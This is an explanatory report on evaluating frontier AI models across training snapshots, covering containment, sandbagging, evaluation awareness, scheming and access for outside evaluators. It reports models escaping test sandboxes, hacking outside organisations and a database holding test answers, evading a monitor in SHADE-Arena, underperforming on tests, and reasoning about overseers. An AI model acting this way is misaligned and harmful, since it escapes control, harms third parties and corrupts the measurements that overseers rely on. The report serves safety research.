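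To test a snapshot for hacking ability, a developer gives a possibly dangerous model hacking tools and tells it to use them. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the ExploitGym test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails. The models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, including answers to the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model.

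After retrospective tests, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. But testers remove such safeguards because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. The version that gives the best measurement of a model's abilities is therefore also one of the most dangerous to run, and running it safely depends heavily on the test environment.

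Other organisations had similar failures. A few days later, three Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and hacked outside organisations, Infosecurity Magazine reports. AISI then published a report on OpenAI and Anthropic models that had targeted real people and organisations during tests. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

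Testing more snapshots raises the total risk of an escape, just as making more attempts raises pass@k. If, for illustration, each round of hacking tests had an independent 1% chance of an escape, the total risk would be about 6% over six rounds and 18% over twenty. The real chance per round probably rises as the snapshots become more capable and falls as engineers close security gaps.

Weaker snapshots can help find those gaps. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend using snapshots from frontier runs, after a safety analysis, to attack the sandboxes and surrounding systems. If a closely supervised snapshot from the middle of a run finds a way out, engineers can fix the gap before they test a stronger snapshot.

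Stricter isolation may make the tests less accurate. A real attacker can look up documentation and download software, so a model without internet access may perform worse in a test than it would in an attack. The difference may be small for some tests, since gpt-oss rarely found anything helpful online during its hacking challenges.

OpenAI has also tried to react faster. In August, it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false before they were expected to pause the activity. By November, the company had a system that could cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, IT之家 reports. The system speeds up only the last step, because a person or program still has to notice the problem and give the order.

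A containment failure can halt testing as well as training. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a fault in how OpenAI had set up DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. During such a pause, a developer loses its main source of evidence about what its models can do.

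### Time pressure

Companies often make these decisions with a release date approaching. In April 2025, people who had tested OpenAI's models complained to reporters that the company was giving them much less time than before. According to TechBriefly (2025), they had six months to test GPT-4 and found some concerning abilities only after two months, but they expected less than a week to test o3. The Decoder reports that Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance" in its reviews.

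Automated tests can quickly cover abilities that testers already know to measure, but they are less useful for finding unexpected ones. If testers need eight weeks of probing to discover such an ability, and the final round lasts one week, they need access to a snapshot seven weeks before that round begins. That snapshot may lack some of the final model's abilities, so testers would still have to repeat the most informative probes in the final round.

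Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card describes another effect of time pressure. Staff used the model itself to debug the test software, fix problems and analyse results. A misaligned model could use such a role to influence the measurement of its own abilities. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but said it intended to be deliberate about which parts of its testing infrastructure it lets models work on. Giving the work to an older model would be a partial precaution, because no snapshot would then repair the tests used to evaluate it.

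### Whether anyone promises to act on a trend

Developers' advance commitments mostly concern the level of ability a model has reached. In Astra's case, OpenAI acted as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, which is earlier than its framework strictly requires. The framework also lets OpenAI's leadership reject safeguard recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group, subject to oversight by a board committee.

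Google DeepMind's alert threshold and the provision in Anthropic's 2025 policy for limiting further training come closer to a commitment on trends, but both respond to a score near a dangerous level, however quickly the model reached it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, explains that the company does use a trend, tracking signs of misaligned behaviour across the steps of reinforcement learning to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. These signs measure propensity rather than capability, however, and OpenAI does not say what change would trigger which decision.

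No developer appears to have published a promise to act when scores on a dangerous ability rise at a given speed. The basic rule is easy to write. If the threshold is T, the score rises by r points a week and the safeguards take L weeks to prepare, the developer must start preparing when the score reaches

T − r × L

With a threshold of 50%, a rise of 2 points a week and eight weeks of preparation, the starting point is 34%. The difficulty lies in measuring r. Suppose that the rise is steady and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points:

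| Snapshots tested | 95% range for the weekly rise | When to start preparing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two, four weeks apart | 0 to 4.1 points | At a score between 17% and 50% |
| Six, two weeks apart | 1.3 to 2.7 points | At a score between 28% and 40% |

The range from two snapshots is too wide to be much use, but with six, a cautious developer could commit to start preparing safeguards at 28%. That would sometimes be too early, although starting early is a much smaller problem than pausing a run.

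Competition gives companies another reason to avoid such promises, since one that holds back alone may fall behind. In December 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits under which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the company suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, but did not specify the thresholds. A sudden gain in one dangerous skill may not show up in perplexity or in the loss that Anthropic considered in 2023.

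Some outsiders doubt that voluntary commitments are enough. John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, responded to the Astra announcement by calling for meaningful oversight, because the companies had not put safeguards in place when they first warned of the need for them. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to internal resources, including snapshots where an assessment needs them. One of the four, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those subjects do not include dangerous capabilities, but similar access would also let an assessor check how such capabilities change during training.

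The law adds little pressure on developers so far. Transformer reports that California requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use but sets no minimum standard for their safety practices. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety plans. If a company's plan included a numerical rule about trends, auditors could check whether the company had followed it.

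## Abilities that snapshot tests can miss

A rule based on trends in test scores works only if the scores track the model's real abilities. Scores can understate an ability when testers don't fully elicit it, when it grows after the last test, or when the model holds back. Even accurate capability scores don't measure the model's propensity to use its abilities.

### Weak elicitation

A flat trajectory may mean that a skill has stopped improving, or only that the test setup can't bring out the improvement. The setup mattered a great deal when Anthropic ran a test called SHADE-Arena on Claude Opus 4.6. In this test, the instructions tell the model to do an ordinary long task and also a harmful side task, while a weaker AI model watches for suspicious behaviour. The score is the share of attempts in which the model finishes the side task unnoticed:

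| Setting | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With extended thinking, which the monitor can read | Significantly below 18% | 18% |
| Without extended thinking | 26% | 16% |
| With private notes that the monitor can't read | About 46% | 46% |

The newer model looks better in the first setting, worse in the second and no different in the third. A developer who compared two snapshots in only one setting could have reached any of these conclusions, depending on the setting. Anthropic treated the result obtained with private notes as a rough upper bound on what Opus 4.6 could do in this test.

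Sometimes the developer notices the problem. A second test was meant to measure whether a model could act harmfully so rarely that testing before release would miss it. Anthropic found that it had clearly failed to bring out Opus 4.6's ability on this test, placed little trust in the results, and had no other test of the same skill ready. If a slightly poor prompt had instead lowered the score by only five points, the result would have looked plausible and probably nobody would have investigated.

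During reinforcement learning, developers can also track the average score of the model's training attempts without extra testing, but this score is a poor guide to which snapshots deserve a full test. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, reports that the training score can lag behind real ability by about 50 to 100 steps. The score can also rise while accuracy falls, if the model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring. The lag will differ between runs, but a developer who waits for the training score to move may skip the snapshot in which the ability first appeared. The paper recommends basing decisions on the model's performance on problems kept out of training.

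The best protection against weak elicitation is to work hard on eliciting the ability from one late snapshot, then retest the earlier ones with the improved setup. For example, three snapshots might score 30%, 31% and 30% with the routine setup, and a week of work on prompts and tools might raise the third to 48%. If the first two then score 47% and 48%, the trajectory was flat, but at a much higher level. If they score 33% and 40%, the ability was rising and the routine setup failed to show it. Developers can run this check whenever they find a better method, as long as they have kept the old snapshots.

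### Gains after the last snapshot

People can make a model more capable after its release. They can connect it to new tools or let it compute for longer on each task, neither of which changes its parameters, or they can fine-tune it. For example, step-by-step prompting improved GPT-3's performance, and further training by OpenAI raised gpt-oss's biology scores. Snapshot tests before release cannot measure gains that depend on methods nobody has invented yet.

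How much this matters depends on the kind of release. When Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm, they multiply the harm from an AI model by a factor for how people access it. The factor is 1 for a public service that the developer runs. It can be higher for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because people can copy it, fine-tune it, remove its safety training and build it into autonomous software. The paper's values are illustrative guesses, but a higher factor for downloadable models makes sense.

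A developer can keep testing the finished model after release, with the best tools available at the time. Suppose the same parameters score 40% at release, 44% three months later and 49% after six months. Another five-point gain would take the model past a threshold of 50% without any further training. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer could then add safeguards or restrict access. Before publishing a model's parameters, the developer has to estimate the later gains, for example by fine-tuning the model as a well-funded attacker would. The accuracy of that estimate is limited by the methods available at the time.

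### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. It is harder to correct with better prompts, because the model might underperform with those too. A model could have a reason to sandbag if a high score would lead to new restrictions. Anthropic used two methods to look for sandbagging in Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests, and both used snapshots.

For the first check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the random sample of 1,000 test transcripts, some of them from two partly trained snapshots. It looked for refusals, deliberate mistakes, low helpfulness, and any sign that the model had considered such behaviour. A researcher then reviewed the grader's responses that reported possible sandbagging or scored anything concerning at 3 out of 10 or higher. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

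If a grader that never missed a case found no sandbagging in a sample of 1,000 transcripts, the overall rate would be below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If the grader caught only half the cases, the limit would be about 0.6%. But a low overall rate doesn't rule out sandbagging on one important test. Suppose the transcripts came evenly from 200 tasks and the model sandbagged in a tenth of its attempts at one of them. The sample would include only five attempts at that task, so even a grader that never missed a case would have about a 59% chance of finding no sandbagging.

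The check also works best when the model writes down what it is doing. One experiment gives some reason to trust Opus 4.6's written reasoning. Anthropic trained one copy of the base model on a late snapshot's reasoning about mathematics and another on a paraphrase of it. The copies did about equally well on mathematics problems, so the reasoning probably contained little useful information that the paraphrase would have removed. But clear reasoning can still omit important information. When Opus 4.6 worked on the side tasks in SHADE-Arena, it mentioned them in its reasoning only 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5.

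The second check does not depend on the written reasoning. If a model starts sandbagging partway through training, its scores may fall, so Anthropic looked for tasks on which a later snapshot did clearly worse than an earlier one. To count, the 30th percentile of the earlier snapshot's results had to be above the 70th percentile of the later one's. About 200 tasks had enough data, and eight of them met this condition:

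| Tasks | Anthropic's explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Two on AI research | Scores near the maximum, on tests that models could cheat |
| Three on weapons | Later safety-trained snapshots refused, while the helpful-only version scored highly |
| One on hacking | A quirk in how the model behaved with a short context (the text it can work with at once) |
| Two on weapons | Not clearly understood, but probably harmless variation in behaviour |

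This is one of the best published uses of a series of snapshots, because testing only the final model could not have revealed the drops. The last two tasks show the method's limits. Anthropic described its investigation of them as cursory and planned to keep watching for similar drops.

The method checks only for falling scores. If the model's true ability rises from 40% to 60%, but the later snapshot deliberately fails a third of the tasks it could solve, the measured score stays at 40% and the method misses the sandbagging. Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging could easily escape its checks if the model never mentioned it. It thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes revealing their intentions, but expects hidden sandbagging to become a larger concern with more capable models.

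A third approach is to change the model's internal activity. Anthropic recorded this activity for pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other ordinary use, and took the difference. It then weakened the resulting pattern while Opus 4.6 answered two sets of questions from a public biology test. The scores did not change significantly, which is evidence against sandbagging on those questions but fairly weak evidence about the dangerous-capability tests, which were different. In another test, the same method nearly eliminated the model's remarks about being tested, but signs of awareness remained common in its internal activity.

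Training a snapshot on good demonstrations is probably the best way to counter sandbagging, since it often restored the hidden abilities of password-locked models. But nobody has shown that the same amount of training would work on a model that had learned on its own to underperform.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may need to recognise a test before it can behave differently when tested. If this evaluation awareness grows during training, the trend in its scores can change even though the test stays the same.

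In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3. The percentages are the share of cases in which the model's reasoning included a statement that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). The training did not include such tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) explain in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this part of the training aimed to improve capabilities and came before any safety training.

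To see how this could distort a capability score, let A be the model's true success rate, w the share of attempts in which it recognises the test, and d the share of its would-be successes that it deliberately fails when it does. Then

measured score = A × (1 − w × d)

Suppose true ability rises from 45% to 50%, awareness rises from 2% to 20.6%, and an aware model fails half the tasks it could solve. The measured scores are then 44.6% and 44.9%, so almost the whole gain disappears. If an aware model tried harder than usual, the scores would instead overstate the gain.

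The finding doesn't show that this happened. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that this kind of awareness stayed at zero on capability tests throughout the same training. "Metagaming", their broader term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario, rose on both kinds of test. A model that thinks about the grader may be trying to score well, so metagaming could raise capability scores as easily as lower them.

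One of their experiments, which is closer to sandbagging, had the model answer questions after learning that a high score would stop its developer from deploying it. Over the course of training, the model reasoned more and more about being in a test. The researchers did not see this increase when they reversed the rule so that low scores blocked deployment. Misaligned actions in this test rose from 1.7% of samples in the late snapshot to 10.8% in the released o3, so testing the late snapshot alone would have understated the problem. The scenario is artificial, since it tells the model outright what a high score would lead to. But developers' safety policies are public, and a model could learn from them that high scores on some tests lead to restrictions.

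The measurements are open to dispute. An AI grader decides what counts as metagaming, and *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a sceptical response, questions whether the published transcripts show it. During training, the model also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya noticed this only after extensive reading by hand. A grader that had learned to recognise the wording of early snapshots could miss the same reasoning in later ones.

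Awareness can also grow at other stages. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested Olmo 3, an open model family, at four points in training. An AI grader looked for any sign in the models' outputs that they recognised a test:

| Snapshot | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After pretraining | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 3.7% | 3.4% |
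| After preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After training to reason at length | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Most of the increase came with the first round of fine-tuning, although the larger model showed another rise at the end. The researchers also found that the pretrained models had a pattern of internal activity that separated test questions from real users' messages, and that this pattern became clearer after fine-tuning. Real messages differ from test questions in style as well as purpose, so the pattern may partly reflect style.

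The internal pattern barely predicted which outputs would mention a test. Across the study's six models, its correlation with such mentions never exceeded 0.19 and was mostly no better than a random pattern's. A developer who only counts these mentions could therefore seriously underestimate test awareness. The pattern was nearly identical in all the Olmo snapshots after the first fine-tuning, so a detector built for one of them should work on the later ones.

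AISI saw the same gap between remarks and recognition when it tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. According to the results Anthropic published, the snapshot mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when AISI asked it which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing. Counting only remarks would have made the newer model seem less aware of tests, though it was better at recognising them.

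More realistic tests would help. Developers can also check whether a score changes when they weaken the model's internal signs of awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic did. Running that check on several snapshots, rather than one, would show whether the effect grows during training, which would make later scores less reliable.

### Ability and propensity

Capability tests measure whether a model succeeds at a task it is told to do, not whether it would do the task unprompted. Opus 4.6 completed the hidden side tasks in up to 46% of attempts when instructed to. In a different test, Anthropic gave it a chance to sabotage a program whose purpose it was likely to object to. It never did, while the older Claude Opus 4.1 did so 0.8% of the time.

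Two snapshots can have the same hacking score but pose very different risks. If both succeed in 20% of attempts, but one attempts an unauthorised attack in 1 in 1,000 tasks and the other in 1 in 10, the second will carry out 100 times as many successful attacks. OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because of changes in this kind of behaviour, which capability scores tracked over training would not have shown.

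Developers can also test propensity on each snapshot, but the results are harder to generalize. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that such results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. AISI found no sabotage of safety research in its work on Opus 4.6, but it similarly cautioned that a model might sabotage extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

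### Scheming that later training may hide

Early snapshots might reveal more about a model's propensity for scheming than the final model does. Scheming means pursuing goals that the developer did not intend while hiding those intentions or the ability to act on them. Apollo Research argued in 2026 that testing only the final model will not be enough to detect scheming.

One argument is that a model that begins to scheme during reinforcement learning would probably be clumsy at first. It would have to work out its strategy in its written reasoning, and would sometimes misjudge the oversight and misbehave where people could see it. Further training would penalise visible misbehaviour and favour shorter reasoning in which a familiar strategy no longer appears, removing these signs without necessarily removing the goal. Developers might add to the effect by training the model on more innocent-looking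 reasoning whenever they found something alarming. By the end of training, the model could be cautious and its goal hard to detect.

Two results from o3 fit this pattern, but neither is conclusive. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify records, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that misaligned actions fell from 95.2% in the late snapshot to 0.7% in the released model, while metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. The researchers were still working on a way to tell which. A comment on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* notes that the released o3 also scored lower than two other snapshots in that experiment, and suggests that safety training is the likely cause.

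This ambiguity limits what a developer can conclude from a bad early snapshot. Suppose that 1% of training runs end in a scheming model, that half of these runs show clear signs of it during training, and that 5% of the other runs show the same signs before training removes the problem. If the final model's tests can't distinguish the two cases, seeing the signs raises the chance of scheming from 1% to about 9%. That would justify a thorough investigation, but the model would still most likely not be scheming. Seeing no signs lowers the chance only to about 0.5%.

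Apollo's author thinks it somewhat more than 50% likely that scheming, if it arises, will be detectable at some point after pretraining and much harder to detect in the final model. He is less confident that written reasoning becomes less revealing, or that training runs would make it easier to discover a model's own sandbagging, the form of concealment that matters most for capability trajectories.

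Snapshots also don't help if a model learns to scheme during pretraining, because it would do so without any written reasoning, and testers might see nothing suspicious in any snapshot. Apollo considers this unlikely, because predicting text gives a model much less reason to develop goals of its own than training to complete long tasks does. Detecting such a model would require reliable ways of reading its internal activity, and if testers had those, testing only the final model might be enough. Apollo plans to assess training runs itself, so it has an interest in the adoption of such assessments.

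### Giving outsiders access during training

An outside evaluator can test snapshots in two ways. The simpler way is to send the developer a fixed set of tests, which the developer runs on its own snapshots before sending back the transcripts. The other way is for the developer to give the evaluator direct access to the snapshots.

The first arrangement suits repeated capability tests because every snapshot gets the same tasks. But it offers little protection against weak elicitation, since the evaluator can't follow up on a strange answer or fix a poor prompt. The developer also chooses the snapshots and sees the tasks, which it could later train on, even by accident. The evaluator could reduce these last two problems by picking snapshots at random from the developer's storage records and holding back some tasks for the final round. Direct access is more informative because the evaluator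 can try new prompts and tools as results come in.

Developers worry that both snapshot tests and inspections of their training data and methods could expose trade secrets. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk from information that someone could pass on in a sentence. Thousands of reasoning transcripts could help a competitor train its own model, but the developer can keep them on its own computers and limit how much data leaves. An evaluator who learns a new training algorithm can't unlearn it, so the main protection is a confidentiality agreement. Snapshot tests mostly involve the first kind of information, which makes them easier to allow than inspections. Apollo suggests starting inspections with old training runs, or with the data used between two neighbouring snapshots that behave very differently.

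Some protections would make outside evaluation less useful. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, measures under discussion in October 2026 included having company staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time. The second measure would weaken one of Apollo's main arguments for outside assessment, which is that specialists can build expertise by examining several developers' models.

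Apollo expects assessments during training not to delay releases, because they can run alongside training. Its experience with Opus 4.6 supports part of this claim. Apollo got its first snapshot on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic had published the system card by 6 February. Apollo saw no extreme misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested, and designing better experiments would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. With a snapshot from two months earlier, it might have had time to develop those experiments.

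The claim holds only if nothing goes wrong. Someone still has to confirm the main results on the final model, and a serious finding should delay the release. Assessors also need time from engineers who are busy with the same training run.

### What outsiders have tested and published

Several outside organisations have now worked with unfinished models or gained access that could include them:

| Organisation | Access | What it could publish |
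| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6, for three working days | Findings and limitations, in Anthropic's system card |
| Apollo Research | Two snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 | A jointly written summary, in the same card |
| AISI | Two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview | Its own posts, with success counts |
| METR | Employee-level access at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Findings without a company veto, subject to narrow redactions |
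| Apollo Research | Selected snapshots and training records at OpenAI, under a November 2026 agreement | Two reports, subject to redactions |

METR had also received an early version of Anthropic's Model 3. AISI's work on Opus 4.6 was about misalignment, and AISI later confirmed that its conclusions seemed representative of both the main snapshot it tested and the final model. AISI's attack simulations with Mythos Preview are the clearest published case of an outside organization measuring a dangerous ability in two snapshots of one model.

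Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what was redacted. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the most relevant biology expertise in this group but some of the weakest rights. Its access is much narrower than METR's, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report.

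Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an agreement under which Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs either a formal statement from the company or independent proof to publish something it learned from OpenAI's staff. If OpenAI refuses to provide a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

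These terms are better than the ones companies were seeking shortly before. As late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, people familiar with the talks told Reuters, though both companies disputed parts of that account. The companies still choose their evaluators. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Anthropic and Accenture already had a business partnership. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.
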